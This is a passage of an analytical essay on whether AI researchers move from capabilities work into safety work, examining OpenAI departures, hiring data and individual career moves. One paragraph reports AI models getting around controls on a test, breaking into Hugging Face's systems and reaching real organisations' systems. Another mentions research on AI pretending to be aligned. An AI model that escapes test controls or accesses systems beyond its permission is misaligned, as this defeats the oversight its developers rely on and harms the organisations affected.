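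Even in a few months, a senior researcher can start a project that other people finish, and Schulman's paper with Leike may be an example. But that would be a claim about what he accomplished at Anthropic, and his announcement of the move isn't evidence for it.

### Wu, Burda and Burns

Jeffrey Wu moved from capabilities work towards safety work while he was still at OpenAI. In a résumé from his time there, he described training GPT-2 and early versions of GPT-3, which is clearly capabilities work. This work increased the size of OpenAI's largest models from 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 6 billion.

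The résumé also lists work on training models from human judgements, first to write summaries, then to summarise whole books and follow instructions. Wu said he was broadly interested in training AI systems that are honest and kind to people. Besides the work on weak-to-strong generalization, he co-wrote a paper on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret.

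His move from capabilities to safety work was probably gradual. His résumé doesn't date his projects separately, and teaching a model to follow instructions is post-training, which could count as either capabilities or safety work. A count of people who change employers would miss this move. He was already doing safety research when he left OpenAI, so his departure couldn't add a person to safety work, wherever he went next. If he went into pretraining, his departure would be evidence for the claim of a talent drain.

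Wu's next employer is unconfirmed. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that he was one of twelve former employees who asked a judge in April 2025 for permission to comment on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In its response, OpenAI mentioned that some of the twelve worked at Anthropic, but didn't name them.

Yuri Burda's publications follow a similar path. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) aimed to make learning agents more capable by getting them to explore. A fixed, randomly set network turns each observation into a set of features, and a second network learns to predict them. The second network's error is larger when the agent meets something unfamiliar, so a bonus equal to the error rewards the agent for exploring.

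The bibliography *Yuri Burda* continues with a 2021 paper on models trained on code and ends in 2024 with *Let's Verify Step by Step* and a paper on prover-verifier games. *Let's Verify Step by Step* describes training a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. This makes a model's reasoning easier to supervise and also improves results in mathematics, so an engineer on that project could fairly describe the work as either safety or capabilities.

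Papers are a rough guide to people's jobs. For example, the 2021 paper's author list on dblp, a database of computer science publications, includes Leike, whose field was alignment. Burda seems to have moved closer to safety research while at OpenAI, but his exact role in 2024 and his next employer are unconfirmed.

Collin Burns's work at OpenAI is easier to classify. He was first author on the paper on weak-to-strong generalization, which addresses how people could supervise models more able than themselves. That is an alignment problem, although the paper's subtitle mentions "eliciting strong capabilities". His next job is also unconfirmed, but as with Wu, his departure could not count as a move into safety wherever he went, because he already worked on it.

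### Markov, Uesato, Bills and Kingma

Todor Markov was a researcher at Anthropic by April 2025. In a declaration to the court, he accused OpenAI's leaders of using its charter, which promised to put safety first, as a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff. He clearly cares about OpenAI's mission, but someone who works on pretraining could care about it just as much. Goldman reported that most of the other eleven former employees had held jobs in safety, alignment or policy, but described Markov only as a researcher. It is unclear what he worked on at either company.

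Goldman's 2024 article lists Jonathan Uesato and Steven Bills among the departing safety researchers but does not give their job titles or destinations.

Durk Kingma often appears in lists of people who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. He was on OpenAI's founding team but reportedly left for Google in 2018 and joined Anthropic from there in 2024. If so, he doesn't count as a 2024 departure from OpenAI.

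### Counting the nine

| Researcher | Last work at OpenAI | Next employer and work | Last known position | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led superalignment | Anthropic, alignment | Co-leads Alignment Science at Anthropic | New employer, still in safety |
| John Schulman | Led reinforcement learning; by the usual account co-led post-training | Anthropic, to focus on alignment | Joined Murati's start-up in 2025, role unclear | Depends on how post-training counts |
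| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Alignment research | Anthropic, alignment and model safety | Anthropic | New employer, still in safety |
| Collin Burns | Alignment research | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unclear, but not a move into safety |
| Jeffrey Wu | Alignment and interpretability, after earlier work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unclear, but not a move into safety |
| Jonathan Uesato | On Goldman's list of safety departures, job unclear | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
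| Steven Bills | On Goldman's list of safety departures, job unclear | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
| Yuri Burda | Research on checking models' reasoning | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
| Todor Markov | Researcher, on Goldman's list of safety departures | Anthropic, kind of work unclear | Anthropic, as of April 2025 | Unclear |

A strict count includes a move only if it is clear what kind of work the person did before and after it. Under that rule, Schulman is the only person whose inclusion depends on whether post-training counts as capabilities work.

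| Post-training counts as | Capabilities to safety | Safety staff changing employer | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Capabilities work | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Safety work | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The 2024 departures from OpenAI, the best-known example against the talent drain claim, include at most one documented move from capabilities work into safety work, and the person who made it left Anthropic after about half a year.

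There are gaps in what is known about Burda, Markov, Uesato and Bills, but Goldman's article lists all four among researchers who worked on AGI safety. The total would rise to five only if the article were wrong about all of them and each had done capabilities work at OpenAI and safety work afterwards.

The same list includes Schulman, but it is inconsistent to count him both as a safety researcher OpenAI lost and as someone who gave up capabilities work for safety.

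Counting each person's whole career would also add more converts from capabilities to safety. Wu trained GPT-2, and Burda worked on exploration long before he worked on checking reasoning. Both are counterexamples to the claim that people move only from safety to capabilities. But both men seem to have changed direction while at OpenAI, so the change can't be credited to Anthropic or to competition between employers.

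### Kokotajlo's estimate of the loss at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, gave a widely repeated figure for the loss. He told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained, a drop of about 47%. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work, and AGI safety research aims to prevent such systems from causing a catastrophe.

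The estimate rests on one person's knowledge of his former colleagues. Kokotajlo had friends who were still doing this work at OpenAI, so he may well have had good information. But he had left four months before the article appeared, and Goldman didn't publish a list of the 30. With so few people, small disagreements about who counts change the percentage a lot. The loss would be 36% if the true figures were 28 and 18, and 56% if they were 32 and 14.

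Kokotajlo estimated how many of an existing group remained, so his figure leaves out anyone OpenAI hired to replace those who left. It also leaves out staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. Some of those who stayed after the superalignment team closed moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of building capable and safe systems, trusted its scientific approach to risk, and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the estimate, and OpenAI did not offer a different number.

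Kokotajlo's explanation of the departures deserves less confidence than his count. He described people "individually giving up" as the company focused on products, and he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for what would follow. But he couldn't speak for all of them, and three weeks earlier Schulman had publicly given a different reason for leaving.

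One of his complaints does support the offset reading. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, a researcher could produce more useful public work by moving to a less restrictive lab, even with the same job and the same number of colleagues. Checking this would still require comparing what the researchers published before and after they moved.

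The estimate doesn't show where the missing 14 or so people went, though it is often taken as evidence of a drain. It would support that claim only if many of them had taken capabilities jobs. None of the nine researchers is confirmed to have gone directly from OpenAI to such a job, although five have unconfirmed destinations and Markov's work at Anthropic is unclear. Kokotajlo himself later worked on AI risk at a nonprofit. OpenAI may have lost nearly half of its AGI safety researchers while the field as a whole lost far fewer.

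### Whether a rival lab keeps people in the field

Defenders of the offset reading respond to such a low count of role changes by arguing that moves between labs can also keep people in safety work. A safety researcher who loses faith in one lab might leave the field altogether if no rival offered the same kind of job. On this view, Leike's move was valuable even though he was already working on alignment.

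This is a reasonable argument, but its strength depends on how likely each person was to leave the field. If ten safety researchers move to a rival lab and two of them would otherwise have left safety work, the rival has kept two people in the field. The other eight would have done safety work elsewhere.

Leike would probably have stayed in safety research even if he hadn't joined Anthropic. He had already done it at a research institute and two labs, so he could presumably have found a post at Google DeepMind, a university or a nonprofit. Although his long record makes him easy to classify as a safety researcher, he is therefore a poor example of someone Anthropic kept in the field.

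The argument is more plausible for someone like Wu. A person who had trained GPT-2 could probably have chosen among well-paid pretraining jobs, so an attractive alignment job might have determined whether they kept working on capabilities. Schulman had at least as many options. The argument would fit these two best, but the evidence for them is the weakest, because Wu's next employer is unconfirmed and Schulman soon left Anthropic.

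The Decoder reported that in their court filing, the twelve former employees alleged that OpenAI had used its nonprofit governance to recruit people concerned about safety, some of whom had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic. The former employees are in a dispute with the company, but if their allegations are true, at least some of its safety-minded recruits had offers from several labs. Without Anthropic, a number of them could have gone to Google instead, so Anthropic shouldn't be credited with keeping all of them in the field.

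The researchers who left would still have been better off with several potential employers than with one. If OpenAI had been the only lab with an alignment team, the end of its superalignment team could have pushed more people out of alignment work. Competition between labs can protect safety research from one company's change of priorities, and this is the most convincing form of the reply.

The same applies to specialised knowledge. Andrea Vallone said that her research at OpenAI, on how models should respond to users in distress, dealt with a question that had "almost no established precedents" (Field, 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*), so few people could have had comparable experience. She kept that experience in use by moving to Anthropic, although OpenAI had to manage without her.

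Leike's move to Anthropic kept a researcher in safety work but did not add one. His post at OpenAI ended when the company closed the superalignment team, and Anthropic created a similar one. If OpenAI had kept the team and hired someone from outside safety work to lead it, the field would have gained a person. Kokotajlo's figures leave out new hires, so they don't show how many of the other posts OpenAI refilled.

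## What people work on after joining a safety-branded lab or an alignment team

Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner continued doing alignment research when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. But Anthropic has since hired thousands of people for pretraining, products and sales as well as safety. The most widely quoted figures on moves between labs don't separate safety hires from other hires.

### The SignalFire figures

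SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a large database of careers, found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire also found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

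Fortune took these figures as a sign that Anthropic was becoming a leader in the competition for talent, and they support that conclusion. Whether they are evidence against a talent drain depends on who the engineers were and what jobs they took.

SignalFire's database tracks more than 650 million people. Its retention figures rely on public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves, and the firm warns that some entries may be inaccurate or incomplete. Someone who leaves a lab and forgets to update their profile would still look like an employee. The analysis covers 2023 and 2024 and excludes newer labs, such as xAI, that didn't exist for the whole period.

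A LinkedIn profile is also a poor guide to what a person works on. Many labs use the title "member of technical staff" for researchers and engineers alike, whether they pretrain models or study alignment. SignalFire's May 2025 report doesn't define "engineer". *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), which SignalFire published three months later, defined engineers by job title, as software, infrastructure, data and machine-learning engineers and people in similar non-managerial jobs. If the firm used the same definition in May, its count would include an engineer who maintains Anthropic's billing system but might leave out an alignment researcher with the title "research scientist".

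The retention figures cover employees in general, and press reports differ on which ones. Fortune described them as people hired over the last two years, which would include recent hires who had had little time to leave. SignalFire's own text describes people who had joined at least two years earlier, and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* dates their arrival to between 2021 and early 2023. Excluding recent hires makes the comparison fairer but also dated. Revelio Labs estimates that Anthropic's staff grew more than sevenfold between 2023 and June 2026, so the employees counted in its 80% retention figure can be only a small part of today's staff. The two-percentage-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind may also represent only a few people. It would be six if Anthropic's group had 300 members.

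Retention also measures whether people stay with an employer, not whether they stay in the same role. An alignment researcher who transferred to a product team would count as retained, while one who left to do the same research at a university would count as a loss. Others leave for unrelated work or study, which reduces the number of people in safety work without adding anyone to capabilities work. According to To Vima, a safety researcher left Anthropic in 2026 to study poetry.

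SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, a career path that doesn't force people into management, and developers' fondness for Claude, not to the company's reputation for safety. These explanations are partly guesswork.

### Head counts and rates

"Eight times more likely" could mean that eight engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went back. It could also mean that the average engineer at OpenAI was eight times as likely to switch as the average engineer at Anthropic. A ratio of head counts and a ratio of rates differ whenever one company has more engineers than the other:

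ratio of head counts = ratio of rates × ratio of company sizes

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which OpenAI starts the year with four times as many engineers as Anthropic.

| | OpenAI to Anthropic | Anthropic to OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the first company | 2,000 | 500 | 4 to 1 |
| Engineers who moved | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
| Share who moved | 4% | 2% | 2 to 1 |

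If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and eight left OpenAI for Anthropic for each one who went the other way, an engineer at OpenAI would be only twice as likely to switch as one at Anthropic. If an OpenAI engineer were instead eight times as likely to switch, 32 would leave for Anthropic for each one who went the other way.

SignalFire's phrase "more likely" suggests that its ratios compare rates. But it explained the DeepMind ratio partly by the size of DeepMind's team, which makes more sense if it was counting people, because a rate already accounts for team size. Outsiders can't convert one kind of ratio into the other because SignalFire published neither the number of moves nor the number of engineers at each lab. Without the number of moves, they also can't tell whether eight to one means 800 people against 100 or 16 against two.

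Even complete figures of this kind couldn't show whether safety work gained anyone. In the example, 80 engineers go to Anthropic and ten leave it. If 20 of the 80 switch from capabilities to safety jobs and everyone else keeps doing the same kind of work, safety gains 20 people. If instead the only change is that ten of the 80 switch from safety jobs to pretraining, safety loses ten. SignalFire would have reported a ratio of eight to one in both cases.

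### Newer figures on the labs

SignalFire (2026) published its next report on tech employment in June. The text gives no new ratios for moves between labs and no retention rate for any single lab, so the figures for 2023 and 2024 remain its latest. The report breaks down the combined workforce of six labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere) but has no category for safety. Human resources and recruiting account for 9.2% of staff, finance for 5.1% and legal work for 2.3%.

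An August 2026 analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm, provides more recent data. It found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). This confirms that Anthropic still attracts DeepMind's staff, but it doesn't update the ratio of nearly 11 to 1, because Nolan gives no figure for moves from Anthropic to DeepMind.

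Zeki's sample is better suited to the question than SignalFire's. It covers 20,900 people at ten companies, including research scientists, research engineers and members of technical staff, and leaves out managers, interns and non-technical workers. But it still groups alignment researchers with pretraining researchers. Zeki sorted the people who joined and left DeepMind by expertise, and found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. It could presumably do the same for safety specialists, but the published results don't include figures for them.

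Some moves support neither side of the usual argument. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed. DeepMind lost all three to Anthropic, but they were known for scientific research, so their departures did not reduce the number of people working on safety.

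Both data firms have also compared how many people each lab hires with how many it loses, and Zeki's estimate for Anthropic is about eight times SignalFire's. Zeki found that Anthropic hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left in 2025, while OpenAI hired 5.7. SignalFire's figures for engineers, which OODA Loop reported, were 2.68 at Anthropic and 2.18 at OpenAI. The firms counted different jobs and may have covered different months, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap is so large that neither estimate deserves much weight on its own.

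These ratios also depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. If two labs each have 100 researchers and lose ten in a year, a lab that doubles in size has to hire 110 people, a ratio of 11 to 1, while a lab that grows by a tenth has to hire 20, a ratio of 2 to 1. The ratios differ even though researchers in both labs were equally likely to leave. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%. Much of the difference between their ratios could therefore come from growth rather than loyalty.

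### How many of Anthropic's staff do safety work

No one appears to have published the share of Anthropic's staff who do safety work. The company names some of its safety teams and their leaders, but those names don't show how many people are on each team. Neither Revelio Labs nor SignalFire counts safety staff separately.

The most important gap in the evidence about what people do after they join is the share who go into safety work. If half of Anthropic's technical recruits did, someone who joined from OpenAI in an unknown role would have a fair chance of being a safety hire, but if the share were one in 20, that person would probably be doing other work.

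The share of staff doing safety work wouldn't be enough alone either, because Anthropic has grown so quickly. Suppose that share fell from 20% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. On Revelio's headcount estimates, the number of safety staff would still have almost quadrupled, from about 123 to about 475. A critic could cite the falling share as evidence of a weaker commitment to safety, and it might mean that the company could have grown its safety teams faster. But the number of people matters more for the drain claim.

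Anthropic could answer the question by publishing each year how many of its technical employees work mainly on safety, and how it defines safety. Critics could dispute how it chose to count post-training, but if it used the same definition every year, readers could at least see whether the number was rising or falling.

### Four people who joined Anthropic

Without totals, the best evidence comes from a few people whose work after moving is public. Nicholas Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025 to continue his research on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can fool or misuse models and how developers can defend them. He may get more done at Anthropic than he did at DeepMind, but he was already doing the same kind of work.

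Andrea Vallone also kept to her field when she arrived from OpenAI in January 2026. Andrej Karpathy, by contrast, joined the pretraining team in May 2026 after spending much of the previous two years on AI education. If his group succeeds in using Claude to speed up pretraining research, he will add more to capabilities work than one researcher normally would. But he didn't leave a safety job, so his arrival isn't an example of a drain.

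| Person | Work before | Work on arrival at Anthropic | Direct effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Adversarial machine learning at Google DeepMind | Adversarial machine learning | No one added or lost |
| Andrea Vallone | Safety research at OpenAI | Alignment | No one added or lost |
| Andrej Karpathy | AI education | Pretraining | No one added or lost, but capabilities gained one |
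| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining at OpenAI | Pretraining | No one added or lost |

None of the four moved from capabilities into safety work by joining Anthropic. They all attracted press attention, so they aren't a fair sample of its recruits, and a less famous engineer may well have made such a move. But they show that people join the same company for very different jobs. Coxon's case is especially useful because he has explained why he joined and why he left.

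### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, a British mathematician, worried about AI long before he worked on it. At school he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he studied at Cambridge, tried commodity trading, and then joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI. He specialised in pretraining. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* describes him as a core contributor to OpenAI's GPT-4o and a co-author of interpretability research.

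A friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He told the newspaper he had expected governments to coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. His choice has some bearing on the shortfall claim, because he was a newcomer who knew about the risks and chose pretraining anyway. But nothing in his account suggests he would have chosen alignment if labs had been competing less for pretraining staff.

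Coxon moved to Anthropic in May 2026. Mint reports that he thought the company was more transparent about safety than OpenAI, and To Vima says that Anthropic's work on model safety drew him there. Two years earlier, Lazzaro had suggested that engineers might avoid labs they considered reckless, but gave no example of one who had. Coxon is an example, and because he preferred a more careful lab, OpenAI lost a pretraining researcher, as the offset reading would predict.

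But Anthropic put him to work on pretraining as well. His move added no one to safety work and made a safety-branded lab slightly better at building powerful models. His case confirms that a reputation for safety can help a lab recruit for pretraining.

Over the summer, Coxon became more worried. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls on an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Coxon took his concerns to his managers and considered moving to a safety job at Anthropic. According to Mint, he decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

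The Free Press Journal instead reports that Coxon switched from training models to researching how to make them safer a week before he resigned. If so, a list of moves from capabilities into safety should include him, but his case would show how little such a list can reveal, since he would have spent only about a week in the new job.

He resigned on 8 September, after four months. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they can keep any of their shares, so he left too early to receive any. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

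Coxon's public statement criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. To Vima reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest, and he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety, but feared that competition would eventually force it to cut corners.

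His reason for refusing a safety job raises a problem that counting moves into safety can't resolve. If alignment research mainly helps a lab keep building stronger models, then a pretraining engineer who transfers to alignment may still be contributing to the danger. Two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly agreed with much of his warning but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers have ways to nudge models towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align them.

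Someone who shares their fears could reasonably stay, as they did, or leave, as Coxon did. As with the critics Carlsmith answered, the disagreement is about whether safety work inside a lab does enough good, not how much of it there is.

The Standard (2026) reported that, by November, Coxon planned to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on AI safety research. He said he would ideally do such research but doubted there was enough time, and that only political action would slow the companies down. If he becomes a safety researcher, he will have moved from capabilities into safety work after four months at Anthropic. If he campaigns for regulation instead, he will have left capabilities work without joining safety research. He has also promised to give the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, which could fund research by others.

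### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence may have no clear division between safety and capabilities work, whereas an outsider can ask whether a recruit to Anthropic joined the pretraining team or the alignment team. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he resigned from OpenAI. In their launch statement, they named safe superintelligence as the company's only goal and product. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and they described safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve together.

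The founders also said their business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure. That might address one of the complaints that led Leike to leave OpenAI. But a researcher can make models more capable even when no product is planned. Someone at Safe Superintelligence who looks for better ways to train a powerful model is doing capabilities work, even if a colleague works just as hard on controlling it.

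The promise to keep safety ahead would make a difference if the company slowed its capabilities research whenever safety fell behind. The company didn't explain in its launch statement how to measure which was ahead, or what it would do if safety fell behind. Until it does, outsiders can't use the promise to estimate how much of the staff's work is safety work.

Sutskever's move to the company can't have added a person to safety work, because his last major role at OpenAI was co-leading the superalignment team. He has only changed employers if he still works mainly on alignment, but if he now works mainly on capabilities, safety work has lost a senior researcher to a company that presents safety as its whole purpose.

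### Transfers inside labs

Sutskever's clearest change of role happened earlier, while he was still at OpenAI. As chief scientist, he had helped set the direction of research during the GPT-2 and GPT-3 years. In 2023 he and Leike took charge of the new superalignment team, and OpenAI said this would be his main research focus. He is a stronger example of a move from capabilities to safety than John Schulman, whose case depends on how post-training is classified.

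His example is limited, though, because he remained chief scientist, so he probably had other duties, and he left OpenAI less than a year later. Like Wu and Burda, he changed direction without changing employer, so competition between labs can't explain his move unless OpenAI created the team partly to keep people who might otherwise have left.

In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness safety team, to work on improving models' reasoning, which makes them more capable. The company said he would still do some safety work, so the change may have been only partial. In a count of people moving in each direction, his transfer would roughly cancel out Sutskever's.

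Competition could have contributed to Mądry's move even though he didn't change employer. A lab that fears falling behind on reasoning has a reason to assign some of its best researchers to it, including those who work on safety. If that was why OpenAI moved him, the shortfall claim would apply to him, but the company's reasons aren't public.

A lab that needs more people for its main models can also take them from teams that have little to do with safety. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote its main AlphaFold paper over the preceding year, according to Nolan's article on DeepMind. Some went to projects related to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and others to scientific work such as genomics and nuclear fusion. The moves to Gemini projects may have added to capabilities work, but they took people from biology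 rather than alignment.

In the largest of these transfers, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in August 2026. They made up about 3% of the company's staff, based on Revelio Labs' estimate for June. The transfer was not a large shift from capabilities into safety.

The 150 engineers came from product teams, not from pretraining, and none of the three areas, reliability, privacy and security, is alignment. Reliability engineers keep a service running, and privacy engineers protect its users' data. Security is easier to count as safety work, since it can stop thieves from stealing a dangerous model or stop a model from reaching outside systems during a test. We would need to know the engineers' individual jobs to tell how many do that kind of security work and how many protect ordinary company accounts.

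## Moves to nonprofits and government institutes

Independent safety organisations have no pretraining jobs, so a capabilities researcher who joins one to do research has almost certainly changed role as well as employer. Moves to these organisations are therefore a better test of the drain claim than moves between labs, as long as the new arrivals came from capabilities work.

The test has some weaknesses. Nonprofits also employ forecasters and policy staff, whose work may or may not count as safety work. Research at a nonprofit could also help make models more capable. One member of a group working on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals and decision-making, worried about this when the group joined a nonprofit called Resolution. Resolution wants AI to do much of its alignment research, and methods for automating research could have other uses. According to *Resolution has a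 new Agent Foundations team*, the member's best guess was that Resolution would stick to using existing capabilities well and avoid research that might improve them in general.

### Geoffrey Irving and Resolution

Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. In June 2026 he helped launch Sequent, a nonprofit for alignment research. By October, Financial Express was describing him as chief scientist at Resolution, which is the same nonprofit under a new name. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that after the launch he and his colleagues found that a friend of theirs had launched a start-up called Sequent about a month earlier. They renamed the nonprofit within about two weeks.

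Resolution named seven founders. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the UK institute. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, a small organisation that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. All seven were already doing alignment research outside the frontier labs, so the launch didn't add anyone to independent safety work. The UK institute lost its chief scientist and part of its alignment team.

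Irving's earlier career comes closer to a change of role. Resolution credits him with an important part in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, with theoretical work on debate between AI systems, and with leading the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. Building those models was capabilities work, but he also led DeepMind's scalable alignment team before he joined the institute. He is therefore better described as a safety researcher who has built models than as someone who gave up capabilities work. Murfet changed direction more sharply, giving up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. His move added a senior person to safety work, but from a university rather than a capabilities team.

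Even if Resolution brings no new people into safety research, its founding may change what kind of research gets done. Its founders think labs mostly react to problems as they appear, which produces methods that work but little insight into when they will fail. They want reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can control.

One kind of reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Researchers have such proofs for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one. It plans to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, and to run experiments aimed at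 bringing real training methods closer to the ones in the proofs.

Irving told Reed (2026), in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, experiments on today's models may be a poor guide to later ones, and theoretical work becomes more valuable. Resolution's founders also doubt that they could do this work inside a lab. They believe safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, and that someone who joined a lab with a promise of freedom to try another approach would find it hard to resist more urgent work. They had an obvious interest in saying so because they were recruiting. But if they are right, a safety researcher who leaves a lab can widen the range of approaches in the field, even though the number of safety researchers stays the same.

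### Other departures from the labs

Daniel Kokotajlo left a governance job at OpenAI and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. Whether or not forecasting counts as safety work, this wasn't a move from capabilities into safety, because his OpenAI job wasn't in capabilities.

Rishub Jain reportedly left DeepMind in June 2026 for a new nonprofit that works on overseeing AI systems. He had published on oversight while at DeepMind. If that was still his field when he left, he too changed employers but kept doing the same kind of work.

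Joshua Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026 after almost nine years. Expansión (2026) reported that he had been considering leaving for some time and thought it was possible to work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes him as OpenAI's chief futurist and the former head of its mission alignment team. Despite its name, the team's job was to promote the company's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, a broader task than alignment research. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company closed the team and reassigned its seven employees before Achiam became chief futurist.

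Achiam's statement is encouraging for independent organisations, because a senior OpenAI employee thought he could be useful outside the company. But he didn't leave a capabilities job, and it isn't clear where he went. The same is true of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and also left in July. If both joined nonprofits, independent organisations would gain two experienced people from OpenAI, but the number of people in safety work would stay the same.

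| Person | Last work at a lab | Work after leaving | Gave up capabilities work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research at OpenAI | Forecasting at the AI Futures Project | No |
| Geoffrey Irving | Scalable alignment at DeepMind, after building language models | UK AI Security Institute, then Resolution | Earlier in his career, if at all |
| Rishub Jain | DeepMind, where he had published on oversight | Reportedly an oversight nonprofit | Probably not |
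| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist at OpenAI | Unconfirmed | No |

The older independent organisations have a similar history. Paul Christiano ran a language model alignment team at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Beth Barnes also worked on alignment at OpenAI before she started the evaluation project that became METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI's governance team. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which works on safer AI designs, after a career in universities.

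Most of the well-known arrivals from labs already worked on safety or governance, but that might not hold for less senior staff. A nonprofit that runs many tests on models needs good software engineers, and an engineer who left a pretraining team to do that work would probably get no press coverage. No one appears to have published a count of such people. METR, Redwood Research and the UK institute could provide one fairly easily by reporting each technical employee's previous job.

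Even a favourable count would involve small numbers. Resolution calls itself a large organisation, and it aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. If it reached 80 and a quarter came from capabilities jobs, that would be 20 people. That is few compared with the thousands who work at Anthropic alone, although 20 senior researchers could make a real difference to a field short of people who can supervise others. Jacob Coxon, who left pretraining and plans to work for a nonprofit, would be a clearer example than anyone in the table if he goes into safety research.

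### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

People also move from independent organisations to the labs. Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, has explained his reasons in unusual detail. At Open Philanthropy he wrote about whether AI systems might seek power or pretend to be aligned during training. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works on Claude's constitution, its written principles.

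Carlsmith thought his background was especially well suited to that job, and that it would matter more as AI systems gained influence. He also wanted to see how frontier AI development works. He had written for years, fairly abstractly, about how to solve the alignment problem. Inside a lab, he could find out what his ideas had missed and work with the people most likely to put the best available methods into practice.

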